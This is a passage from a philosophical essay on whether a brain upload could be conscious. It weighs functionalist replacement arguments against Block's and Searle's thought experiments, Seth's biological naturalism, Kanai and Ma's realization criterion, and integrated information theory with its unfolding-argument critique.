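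Compressing only part of the brain is a harder case for Chalmers. Suppose engineers replace Joe's visual areas with a small program that sends the same signals to the rest of his brain. The parts that form his judgments are untouched, so he believes he sees as vividly as ever. If he is right, the detailed organisation of his visual areas was never necessary for his visual experience. If he is wrong, he is mistaken about his own experience in a way that Chalmers said no rational being could be. Chalmers could reply that this Joe has a functional defect, since part of his organisation is missing, and that his case resembles blindness denial. But Chalmers would then be accepting that a person can reason well and still be wrong about his experience because of what produces the signals. Block says much the same about the original Joe, except that he treats the silicon as the defect.

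A look-up table is an extreme form of compression that lists every possible sequence of inputs and gives a response to each. Imagine one that reproduces Mara's half of any typed conversation. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages of just 100 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the table. It is still a useful test case, because it would match Mara's behaviour while having almost none of her organisation. When somebody asks about her brother, she remembers him, worries and decides what to say, whereas the machine matches the question to a row and prints the response. Udell and Schwitzgebel mention such a table as something a theorist could reasonably refuse to call conscious, however well it talked.

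If the builders filled in the table's rows by running a full emulation of Mara on every possible message, any experiences would have occurred during those runs, and the finished table would only record the results.

But look-up tables aren't a problem in themselves. A chip that replaces one neuron may well work by looking up its next state in a small table, and Chalmers's definition permits this because it doesn't restrict how a component works inside. A hundred billion small tables connected like neurons would preserve Mara's organisation, but one enormous table would not. Engineers could in principle turn the first arrangement into the second by merging neighbouring tables, two at a time, without changing how the system behaved. At some point it would stop being a functional duplicate. People who accept the fading argument need to explain which mergers matter, and they can't use the argument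 to do so, because its conclusion covers only systems that keep the original organisation.

Replayed brain activity is the opposite case, in which the same things happen inside the system but have different causes. Suppose that Mara's upload listens to a Bach suite for ten minutes while technicians record every state of every simulated neuron. They then disconnect the neurons, so that none affects any other, and use the recording to put each one through the same states at the same times. If somebody interrupted the music with a question, the original upload would answer, but the replay would continue unchanged.

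Organizational invariance does not imply that the replay is conscious. A system's functional organization includes how each component would respond if the others were in different states, and the neurons in the replay no longer respond to one another. But the technicians could disconnect the neurons one at a time, driving each from the recording while the others carried on normally. As long as the music was the same, every neuron would go through the same states as the first time. If the original had experience and the replay has none, it is puzzling that the experience disappeared although the activity never changed.

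A defender of Chalmers can say that the system's functioning did change, because at each step it lost some ability to respond to events that could have happened but didn't. This fits his claim that experience fades only when functioning does. But it implies that Mara's experience during those ten minutes depends partly on what her neurons would have done if the music had been different. Anyone who rejects that can say that the replay is conscious, in which case the pattern of activity matters and the causal organisation does not, or that experience depends on the physical processes that produce the activity. The fading argument gives no reason to choose among these answers, because every system between Dave and Robot keeps both the activity and the causal connections.

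The company could expose a replay by asking it an unexpected question, but no amount of conversation would distinguish an exact duplicate from a good enough compressed program. To tell those two apart, Mara would need to know how the system works inside and at what level of detail it matches her brain. If it matches neuron by neuron, along with whatever else in the brain turns out to matter, the replacement argument gives her a substantial reason to expect it to have her experiences, though someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness could reject it. If the company has copied only her behaviour, the argument gives her no reason to expect the system to have any experience.

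## Biological theories and the objection that a simulation is not the real thing

People who think that experience depends on what a brain is made of, or on what its living cells do, find the replacement argument unconvincing. Philosophers first raised this doubt by imagining systems that have the right organisation but seem to have no experience. Neuroscientists have since added reasons based on how cells work. A simpler objection, often made alongside these, is that an upload is a simulation of a brain, and a simulated brain should no more be conscious than a simulated storm is wet.

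### A nation organised like a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined the population of China controlling an artificial body. Each of a billion people has a two-way radio and one simple task: sending a certain signal whenever a certain other signal arrives. Satellites display the system's overall state to everyone. For an hour, the body behaves as if it had a human brain. Block doubted that the system as a whole would have any experience of its own. If it has none, a person's functional organisation is not enough for experience.

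Like the nation, Mara's upload would have her organisation in unusual materials. But much of what makes the nation seem mindless does not apply to a computer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a billion people with one task each would follow a far coarser description of a person than Chalmers's principle requires. They would also take seconds over steps that take neurons milliseconds. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that it is unclear whether the example shows that nothing built to compute can be conscious, or only that the steps of a conscious process must be close enough together in space and time. A fast, compact computer could meet that requirement.

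The nation may also seem mindless because its parts have minds of their own, but Block did not think this showed that it was mindless. He described tiny aliens whose spaceships behave exactly like elementary particles, and supposed that a person's body gradually came to consist of them. He saw no reason to think that the person's mental life would end. The nation example therefore supports a general doubt about functional organisation, but it identifies nothing that a brain has and the nation lacks, so Mara cannot use it to check whether her upload would lack the same thing.

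### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about understanding language, although people often apply its argument to experience. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to write in reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Since the man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

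Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that the man's brain would then support a second mind, which understood Chinese although he did not. Chalmers makes a similar reply about his single record-keeping worker.

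Mara's upload would follow rules that describe neurons rather than rules for conversation, and Searle considered a similar case. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the network copies the pattern of neuron firings without the brain's power to produce mental states. But water in one pipe does cause changes in the next, and a functionalist will say that the brain's power to produce mental states consists of causal relations like this. Searle allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would have a mind. On his view, Mara's upload would lack those powers, but he didn't say what they are.

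A related argument starts from the claim that a computer's states have no meaning of their own. Worden (2025) argues in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* that the information needed to read voltages as facts about the world is never inside the computer. Since conscious experience contains information about the world, he concludes that a computer cannot be conscious. Campero and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that puts out five volts only when both of its inputs are at five volts. If five volts stands for "true", the circuit computes "and", but if five volts stands for "false", it computes "or".

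However, relabelling the voltages would not change what the upload does. If a certain pattern of voltages arises whenever Mara's brother rings, and causes the upload to pick up the phone, the pattern will have that effect whether or not anybody interprets it. A functionalist who ties experience to such causal relations does not need an interpreter. Worden also applies his argument to brains, and infers that something besides computation must be going on in them. Even if he is right, whether an upload could be conscious depends on what that other thing is.

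### Life and metabolism

Searle called his position biological naturalism, a name that now covers several views. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) uses the name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not insist that life must be carbon-based.

Part of Seth's case is that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same results on different machines, but there was no evolutionary pressure to keep a brain's activity independent of its materials. Seth borrows an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao: nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. He also cites evidence that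 some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which would make their firing both a signal and a form of cell maintenance. Silicon circuits can also depend on their physical details if they aren't designed to avoid it. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

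These facts are a greater problem for a chip in a living brain than for an upload. An upload's program could store a level of nitric oxide for each point in the simulated tissue, and numbers for the chemicals that the firing clears away. The added data would make the program larger, perhaps impossibly large, but would not show that the upload lacked experience. So the examples are mainly evidence about how much detail the company must copy.

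Researchers may be able to measure that. Seth describes tests of whether a system's large-scale activity is "causally closed", meaning that once the large-scale state is fixed, changes to the finer details don't affect what happens at that scale. If Mara's neural activity were closed in this sense, her technicians could ignore individual molecules. If nothing above the level of molecules were closed, an upload that simplified the molecules would come to behave differently than she would have.

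Seth adds an argument about energy. A digital computer uses energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which allows a program to outlast any particular machine. He doubts that brains can work this way, because they run on so little energy. If brains compute at all, they may perform what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which cannot be separated from the hardware it runs on. A digital computer could still simulate a mortal computation, but it would run different computations to do so, and the match might be inexact. Seth leaves open whether that would matter for experience.

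Seth's case also rests on a theory of perception he favours, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions, and that our experience is its best guess about what causes those signals. Some of these guesses are about the body's own condition, such as its heartbeat, and serve mainly to keep that condition within the limits needed for survival. He links these guesses to emotions, which feel good or bad in a way that the sight of a table does not.

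Self-regulation also occurs within each neuron, which has to keep itself alive. Cells continually rebuild their own parts and maintain their own boundaries, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth suspects that experience depends on self-regulation at every level, down to the cell. He connects the cell with the perceiving brain through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which both persist by minimising a quantity related to how unexpected their states are. He acknowledges that scientists dispute the principle's larger claims.

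If this is right, Mara's upload would lack the necessary metabolism, because the computer would only store numbers representing her neurons' energy use. If the simulated neurons ran out of simulated energy, the program would record that they had died, but the processor would keep running. Her artificial body might have real needs, such as charging its battery and avoiding damage. Seth accepts that a robot could regulate itself in this way, but the robot would still not produce its own parts.

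The evidence that experience itself requires metabolism is thin. People lose consciousness soon after their brains run short of oxygen, but they also lose it soon after their hearts stop, and few people think the heartbeat is part of an experience. Metabolism might likewise only keep neurons able to signal. Researchers struggle to test whether it does more, because anything that disturbs a neuron's metabolism usually disturbs its signals too. Seth reports a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. Confirming this would strengthen the biological case, but researchers would still have to show that the loss of signalling did not explain the loss of consciousness.

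Living tissue is evidently not sufficient for experience, because brains also do a great deal unconsciously. Gidon, Aru and Larkum raise this in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) as a puzzle for functionalists, who have to explain why only some of the brain's computations feel like something. But biological naturalists face a similar puzzle, since the unconscious processes take place in living neurons too. Seth also points out that every system known to be conscious is alive, but every such system has a nervous system with a complex organisation as well, so the observation does not favour either side. He says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

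### Roles and the mechanisms that fill them

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) makes a more limited claim, which depends on a distinction between a role, a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer, the mechanism that fills the role. Fragility, for example, is a role because a fragile thing breaks when hit. One molecular structure fills that role in a wine glass and another in a dry biscuit. According to the summary in *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block complains that many theories of consciousness consider only the computational roles and neglect the possibility that the underlying biological mechanisms are necessary too.

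Mara's upload would have the computational roles but not those mechanisms, which in a brain include the flow of charged atoms across cell membranes. A functionalist may object that these mechanisms also have roles, at a finer scale, and that a sufficiently detailed upload would copy those roles too. *Does consciousness require biology?* reports Block's reply that if we look at finer and finer scales, we must eventually reach something that is not computational. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that experience depends on this bottom layer rather than on the computations above it.

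In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) say that pointing to biological material does not explain why it is necessary for consciousness, so defenders of biological theories must say what the material does. This request is reasonable but not entirely neutral, because a functionalist can propose building something else that does the same thing. Block can fairly object that the request assumes only the material's function could matter.

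To test Block's suggestion, researchers would need two systems with the same roles but different mechanisms, and a way to tell whether both were conscious. Healthy human brains cannot provide such a pair. Comparisons with other animals help a little. Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that certain biological properties probably matter, and that flies have them but computers do not. He therefore rejects the common view that some artificial systems may be about as likely to be sentient as earthworms or flies. A detailed upload of Mara is a far better candidate for experience than a fly if roles are what count, but the fly may be the better candidate if mechanisms count. Because very simple animals have so little of the human brain's organisation, strong evidence that they have experiences would give some support to the biological view.

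### Whether a simulated storm is wet

"Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," Seth writes. A simulated storm also puts no weight on a roof, and a simulated stomach cannot digest food. These properties depend on particular materials or on their effects on other things.

Other properties survive simulation. A simulated pocket calculator that receives 7 and 5 and returns 12 has really added them. A computer that simulates a chess player makes real moves and can win the game. Seth accepts that computers play chess, and says a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system does. Mara's upload could therefore work out a fingering for a difficult passage, but it would have no blood pressure, only a number representing it.

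The storm analogy assumes that experience is like wetness, which a computer simulation does not produce. Functionalists dispute this, and think experience is more like addition, which a computer really does perform. A biological naturalist may have good reasons for siding with wetness, but the storm analogy adds nothing to those reasons. A functionalist who used the analogy with addition to prove that uploads are conscious would also be assuming the point in dispute. As *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes, a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone does not show that biology is necessary for consciousness.

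Some people answer that the simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people caught in it. Seth correctly objects that this assumes simulated people can feel things. Kanai and Ma make the more careful point that simulated water can still dissolve simulated salt and make a simulated body float. A simulation can therefore preserve many of water's causal relations without its material, but this leaves open whether experience consists of relations.

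Mara's upload would have an artificial body that could draw a real bow across real strings, but these real effects would not show that any experience accompanies the upload's processing. Similarly, if engineers connected a weather model to sprinklers, the water in the sprinklers would make people wet, but the model itself would still be dry. Seth says that simulating a brain would be guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness. This is a weaker claim than saying that a simulation could not produce consciousness.

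### From simulating a computation to realizing it

Kanai and Ma think the word "simulation" covers several different relations between a machine and a brain. A machine externally simulates a brain if an observer interprets its states as standing for the brain's states. It implements a computation if its physical states change in step with the computation across the whole range of inputs and disturbances, not just in one run. It intrinsically realizes the computation if those states are also real divisions in the machine that affect how it responds when disturbed. It duplicates the brain if it also copies the relevant physical material. Kanai and Ma argue that if experience is computational, it depends on intrinsic realization, so external simulation is too little and duplication is more than necessary.

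The requirement of real divisions answers an old objection to computational functionalism. According to the objection, an observer who is free to group and label physical states in any way could match the changing states of a rock to the steps of almost any program. Kanai and Ma reply that the observer imposes these groupings. If someone disturbs the rock, the states matched to the program will not change as the program's states would.

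They illustrate their criterion with a tiny system that holds two binary digits, x and y, and receives a binary input u. At each step,

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is x. If both digits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs run 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

A machine with one memory register for x and another for y produces this sequence. A table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs also produces it, as does a recording of this run. But if an engineer forces the machine's y register to 0 after the first step, all the later outputs become 0. The table and the recording can't be changed in a corresponding way, because neither contains a part that does what y does. A circuit with a fresh set of components for each step would also give the right outputs, but no single component would serve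 as y throughout. Kanai and Ma say that only the machine with registers fully realizes the system's internal organisation. They leave the question of whether lasting components matter for experience to theories of consciousness.

This suggests a way to examine an upload besides talking to it. Technicians could disturb one simulated neuron and see whether the rest of the system responded as the brain would have. A compressed program with no part corresponding to that neuron would fail the test. But Mara's scan would destroy her brain, so the technicians would have to predict how her brain would have responded from measurements made beforehand or from studies of other brains.

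Kanai and Ma's main result is that if experience depends only on a system's internal causal organisation, then a machine that realizes the brain's organisation has the same experiences as the brain. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. Their contribution is to make precise what "the same organisation" has to mean, a question that Chalmers's organizational invariance also raises.

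The result does show that calling Mara's upload a simulation is not an argument against its being conscious. A critic has to identify a structure that the upload lacks. Biological naturalists can do this, as Seth does by pointing to metabolism and self-production. Kanai and Ma agree that if such features are essential to experience, they belong in K, and an upload without them fails. They do not claim to have shown that these features are inessential.

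No upload would match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. Suppose that the upload's organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε, and that the difference in experience is never more than L times the difference in organisation. Then the experiences differ by less than L × ε. Nobody can yet put numbers to these quantities. The bound also assumes that experience doesn't vanish suddenly at some small change in organisation, since no finite L would allow for that. Kanai and Ma have worked out the formal framework only for systems that move through a finite number of states in separate, predictable steps, whereas brains are continuous and noisy.

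They also leave open which level of organisation matters. A computer running Mara's upload is organised at the level of its transistors and, above that, at the level of the simulated neurons. If experience depends on the higher level, her upload may have the right organisation. If it depends on the transistors, her upload may be organised like any other program on the same processor, as proponents of integrated information theory argue. Kanai and Ma allow for experience at more than one level but do not prove that it occurs. They do not claim that ordinary digital computers could realise the organisation of a human brain.

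### Uncomputable, not enough, or the wrong hardware

Opponents of uploading often conflate three claims: that no computer could do what the brain does, that doing it would not be enough for experience, and that today's machines are the wrong kind. Campero and colleagues separate such claims by sorting 14 objections to digital consciousness according to whether each concerns a system's inputs and outputs, the steps between them, or the physical structure that carries out those steps. They also grade the objections by strength. Some deny that computation is all that matters but allow that digital machines could be conscious, some predict that conscious digital machines would be very hard to build, and some claim they are impossible.

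If the brain's function cannot be computed, Mara's upload would be an imperfect copy rather than a functional duplicate, and so could not be a zombie upload. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem that the brain's function cannot be computed, on the ground that people can recognise mathematical truths that no fixed formal system can prove. Others appeal to chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow until no simulation can follow the exact course of events. But Mara's own brain would also take a different course if its temperature changed slightly, and she would still be herself. An upload only needs to behave in one of the ways she might have. Campero and colleagues say it is not yet known whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot and, if they do, whether experience would require it.

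Some critics accept that a digital computer could calculate everything the brain does, but think experience requires analog processing, which uses continuous physical quantities directly. Campero and colleagues note that if these critics are right, uploading to a digital computer could not preserve consciousness. The requirement would not rule out consciousness in every machine, since engineers can build analog ones.

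If computation is not enough for experience, the upload could do everything Mara did and still have none. Searle's argument, Block's suggestion about mechanisms, and the theory that experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic fields are all reasons to doubt that it is enough. But even if one of them is right that computation is not enough, the upload might not be a zombie, because the computer might happen to have whatever else experience requires. The essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* makes this criticism of Seth, who sometimes writes as if conscious AI were possible only if computational functionalism were true. It adds that only about a third of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers accepted functionalism, so Mara should not treat computational functionalism as settled either.

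If only present hardware is unsuitable, Mara could wait for a different machine. The kind of machine she would need depends on why present hardware is unsuitable. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. He emphasises large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain as well as connections between neurons, and a specially built chip might reproduce those rhythms. The chip would still not make its own parts, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks experience requires self-production.

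Campero and colleagues place Seth's earlier work among the objections that predict practical difficulty. In his 2025 paper, Seth leans towards the stronger view that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. If that view is right, better scanning or programming would not make a conventional digital upload conscious.

Mara therefore has no proof that her upload would lack experience, but she knows it would lack metabolism and self-production, and nobody has shown that experience can occur without them. The company's engineers might discover that the brain does something uncomputable when their copies go wrong, but if computation is not enough for experience, the copies could work perfectly and the engineers would have no sign that experience was missing.

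## Integrated information theory: the same computation without the same experience

Biological naturalists think experience may depend on something that living cells do and an upload doesn't. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi thinks the problem is the computer's wiring. In 2004 he proposed integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that experience depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. Silicon parts could in principle do this as well as neurons do, but Tononi and his colleagues argue that the parts of an ordinary computer don't, whatever program it runs. If they are right, such a computer could reproduce every step of Mara's neural processing and have none of her experience.

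### From experience to a measure of a physical system

IIT starts from five properties that its proponents think nobody can deny of any experience, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start from brains or behaviour. According to Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, every experience exists for the one who has it, is one specific experience among many possible ones, does not divide into separate experiences, has a definite border, and has an inner structure. Someone looking at a bedroom, for example, sees its left and right sides together in one view, and that view does not extend behind their head.

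The theory then turns each property into a requirement on physical systems. "Physical" here means only having cause-effect power, the ability to affect something and be affected in turn. Researchers describe a system as a set of units, each on or off. They put the units into every possible combination of states, observe what happens next, and record the results in a transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of each next state for each present state. To support experience, the system must have cause-effect power over itself, and must have it as a whole.

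*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains how to measure this wholeness. Researchers divide the system into parts, block the influence of one part on another, and calculate how much less the system determines about its own past and future. The loss from the division that makes the least difference is the system's integrated information, written φs. If some division makes no difference, φs is zero and the system is only a collection of parts.

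Any large system contains many overlapping sets of units with some integrated information. Since an experience has a definite border, IIT holds that only one of these overlapping sets has an experience, the one with the highest φs, called a complex. Researchers then set its units aside and look for the next complex among the rest, so no unit belongs to two. The same rule selects the scale of description. If groups of neurons over a tenth of a second give a higher φs than single neurons over a millisecond, the groups are the real units.

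The last step describes what each complex's experience is like. Any subset of its units may constrain what other units were doing and will do next. IIT calls these constraints distinctions, and the overlaps between them relations. The pattern they form is supposed to be the quality of the experience, and their total strength, Φ, is supposed to be its quantity. IIT uses φs, by contrast, to determine which things have experience at all.

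The most doubtful step is the one from experience to physics. Mara may agree that her experience of a sarabande is a unified whole and still ask why the machinery behind it must be unified in this mathematical sense. Hanson and Walker (2019) point out in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* that a person can accept IIT's claims about experience but reject Φ as its measure, and that the theory's proponents have revised the measure several times.

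### A loop and a chain

Two units, A and B, are enough to show how the calculation works. In a loop, each unit copies the other's previous state. In a chain, B still copies A, but A takes its state from a switch outside the pair that is equally likely to be on or off.

| Present state (A, B) | Next state of the loop | Next state of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 1 |
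| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 1 |

If the loop is in state 1, 0, its next state will be 0, 1 with probability 1. If a random signal replaces A's influence on B, A will still become 0, but B will become 1 only half the time, so the probability of 0, 1 falls to ½. The loss is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Blocking B's influence on A also loses 1 bit, and the corresponding calculation for the loop's previous state gives the same result. Because every division causes a loss, the loop is an irreducible whole.

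The chain in state 1, 0 will move to 0, 1 or 1, 1, each with probability ½. B has no influence on A, so blocking that direction leaves the probabilities at ½, and the loss is log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0. Blocking the influence of A on B would give a loss above zero, but φs is the smallest loss from any cut, so it is zero. The published formula has further steps, such as an adjustment for the size of the cut, but it also gives zero for any system in which influence runs only one way.

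If the loop gains a third unit, C, that copies A and affects neither A nor B, the set of three has a φs of zero, because blocking C's influence on the others changes nothing. The pair A and B still has a positive φs, so the pair is the complex and C lies outside it. IIT's proponents give a similar explanation of why the motor neurons in a person's spinal cord contribute nothing directly to experience, although the brain constantly drives them.

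IIT also implies that the loop has a minute amount of experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, accept that some very simple systems may have a little experience. Many people will find this hard to believe, but under IIT, experience does not require intelligence, a body or a brain.

### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) applies the theory to a tiny but complete computer. The computer has 117 on-off units and, like ordinary computers, stores its program in memory. It was designed to simulate a target system of four on-off units, called P, Q, R and S, which affect one another strongly enough to form a single complex.

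Four data registers hold the current states of the simulated P, Q, R and S. Other registers hold the program, which is the target's transition table. A circuit called a multiplexer uses the four current states to select the next ones from the table. Buffer units hold the result until a clock signal lets the data registers load it. After eight updates of the computer's units, the data registers show the state that the target reaches in one update. The two systems go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

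Because IIT makes no distinction between materials, the researchers could apply the same calculation to both systems. Marshall and colleagues report these results:

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for a system of four units | 6 or less in each complex |

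The computer does what the target does, but it breaks up into 24 small complexes, none of which corresponds to the target. Marshall and colleagues attribute this largely to bottlenecks, central components through which influences between parts of the machine must pass. The chain of two units suggests another way for a whole machine to fail to be a single complex. If a clock drives the other components and nothing in the machine affects the clock, blocking influence on the clock changes nothing, so a system that includes it has a φs of zero.

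The researchers then replaced the target with four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule by which each unit's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours'. The computer could also simulate this target, which had a very different causal structure from the first, but the computer's own complexes remained small and simple. Loading a new program changes the on-off settings of certain units, and so the computer's state, but not its wiring. The researchers found the same fragmentation across the machine's states. They therefore conclude that no program, including an emulation of a brain, would give such a machine a rich experience.

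A functionalist will object that this analysis describes the computer at the wrong scale. If we treat the register for P and the circuitry that updates it as one large unit, do the same for Q, R and S, and count eight updates as one moment, the four large units behave exactly as the target does. IIT already permits large units, so it might seem that the computer should have the target's experience.

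Marshall and colleagues answer that a large unit must itself be an integrated whole, since a system with irreducible causal power cannot consist of parts that have none. The computer's integrated parts do not correspond to P, Q, R and S, which all depend on shared circuitry. The argument against computers would fail without the requirement that large units be integrated, and someone could accept that experience is unified without accepting that requirement. Kanai and Ma's proposed disturbance test is more favourable to the computer, because changing the register for P alters the later simulated states just as changing P would alter the target's later states.

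### From 117 units to a brain

Nobody has calculated Φ for a commercial processor or for a human brain. A system of four units has 16 possible states and one of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and the calculation also requires searching through the ways of grouping and dividing the units. Findlay and colleagues could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks permit shortcuts. Applying their result to Mara therefore means assuming, without a calculation in either case, that the machine running her upload would also break up into small complexes and that her brain does not.

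The argument for the first is that engineers could enlarge the small computer until it could simulate anything, without removing the features that break it up. This is reasonable for larger machines of the same design. But a data centre contains many processors that constantly exchange information, and somebody would have to show that no large complex forms among them. IIT's proponents differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. Tononi and Boly say that the theory can already prove that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they did everything we do. The evidence supports the more cautious wording of Findlay and colleagues, who write that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in a brain without replicating its experience.

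Even on the stronger view, the computer would contain some experience, because each small complex would have its own trace of it. Tononi and Koch say that a computer running a faithful simulation of a brain would experience "next to nothing". If Mara's upload played a cello suite, none of the computer's small complexes would hear it. Tononi and Boly describe similar fragments in the human brain, outside the main complex, as "ontological dust".

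### Physical zombies, functional zombies and hardware like a brain

According to IIT, an experience is identical to the causal structure of a complex. Mara's physical twin would have the same neurons with the same connections in the same states, so it would have the same complex and the same experience. No world where IIT is true therefore contains p-zombies. Its proponents Tononi and Koch do not try to answer whether the theory could have been false, a question they compare to asking whether there could be a universe without quantum mechanics. Chalmers can therefore still say that worlds with other laws contain p-zombies.

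Functional zombies are different, because systems with different wiring can perform the same function. IIT implies that an upload on a conventional computer would be a functional zombie, or very nearly one, but it does not imply this about every artificial brain. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are, and they see no reason to require that it also be made of living material.

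IIT is therefore closer to Chalmers's view than it first appears. If each silicon chip in Robot's head replaces one neuron and has its own physical connections to the others, the brain's feedback loops remain, and Robot may well be conscious. The two views disagree about Chalmers's single worker with the written records, because in IIT the records have no causal power of their own and the worker is an extreme bottleneck. Under IIT, consciousness depends on how a system's parts are physically connected rather than on whether they are silicon, so the theory would treat two silicon copies of Mara differently if engineers had connected their parts differently.

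Neuromorphic computers, which have many small processing elements connected somewhat like neurons, might meet IIT's requirements. But a chip that imitates a neuron has to count as one integrated unit, and a chip that contains a miniature conventional computer might not. Marshall and colleagues propose programming a neuromorphic machine to simulate a small target and then comparing the causal structures of the two. They say the machine might have almost no structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches it. In the second case, Mara's upload would have experiences unrelated to the music it was playing.

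### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, an objection to all theories that tie experience to causal structure and let it vary independently of behaviour. A network with feedback uses the same parts repeatedly, because its state at one moment helps to determine its state at the next. Engineers can unfold such a network by building a copy for each moment and having each copy pass its results to the next. Signals then travel in only one direction, but the outputs are the same until the copies run out. If Mara's brain worked in steps of one millisecond, an hour of conversation would require 3.6 million copies of it. Nobody will build such a network, but the argument requires only that it be possible.

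IIT gives the unfolded system a Φ of zero, although it would describe its experiences exactly as Mara would. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) explains why this is a problem. Scientists cannot observe another person's experience, so to test theories they infer it from behaviour, including reports. If identical behaviour always indicates identical experience, IIT is already false. If it does not, reports can never show that IIT is wrong about the unfolded system, and that part of the theory is untestable. Hanson and Walker accuse IIT's proponents of relying on reports in the laboratory but rejecting them to defend the possibility of zombies. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) extends the argument to other theories whose predictions can change while all the evidence scientists use to infer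 experience stays the same.

Albantakis and Tononi accept that a system without feedback could in principle reproduce complex human behaviour, but say it would have no experience. They hold that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does. Marshall and colleagues add that researchers should test the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness is not in doubt, before extending it to harder cases. This is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, since reports may be good evidence only in creatures built as we are. A doctor, for example, can believe patients who report pain without believing a loudspeaker that plays the same words.

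But the defence does not supply evidence for the disputed claim. The brain's feedback and its functions occur together in every healthy adult, so studying healthy adults cannot easily show which of them matters for experience. The biological theories face the same difficulty. If this difficulty disqualifies IIT as science, it disqualifies any theory on which Mara's upload could be a zombie, and few people would conclude from that alone that the upload must be conscious.

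### Zombies of the same size

An unfolded brain is vastly larger than the original, so a defender of IIT might say that size matters and that feedback lets a compact system do so much. Hanson and Walker tried to rule out this reply by describing feed-forward systems that have exactly as many states as their counterparts with feedback and move between those states in the same order.

One of their examples is a tollbooth controller that raises a barrier after receiving eight coins. It needs eight internal states, which an engineer can store in three memory units by labeling each state with three binary digits. In ordinary binary counting (000, 001, 010, 011 and so on), the last digit changes with every coin, the middle digit changes only if the last is 1, and the first changes only if both the others are 1. The last digit influences the other two, but they don't influence it. If the engineer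 instead uses the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, the next value of each digit depends on both of the others, so the circuit has feedback. Both circuits raise the barrier after the eighth coin.

Hanson and Walker used the then-current version of IIT to calculate Φ for two controllers. Φ was zero for the one with carefully chosen labels and positive for the one with randomly assigned labels. They argue that Φ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of internal code, and that there is no reason to think this choice affects experience. In their view, any acceptable measure of consciousness should be the same for both controllers.

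A defender of IIT can reply that the digits are states of real components, so changing the code means changing the wiring. Forcing the first memory unit to a different value would change how the other two behave in one circuit but not in the other, and IIT is about this kind of causal difference. Chalmers does not have to treat the controllers as equivalent either, because organizational invariance applies only to systems whose components are related in the same way. Hanson and Walker have a good objection to the claim that only physical feedback could explain the unity of experience, but they have not shown that the sequence of states is all that matters.

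### Tononi's digital twin

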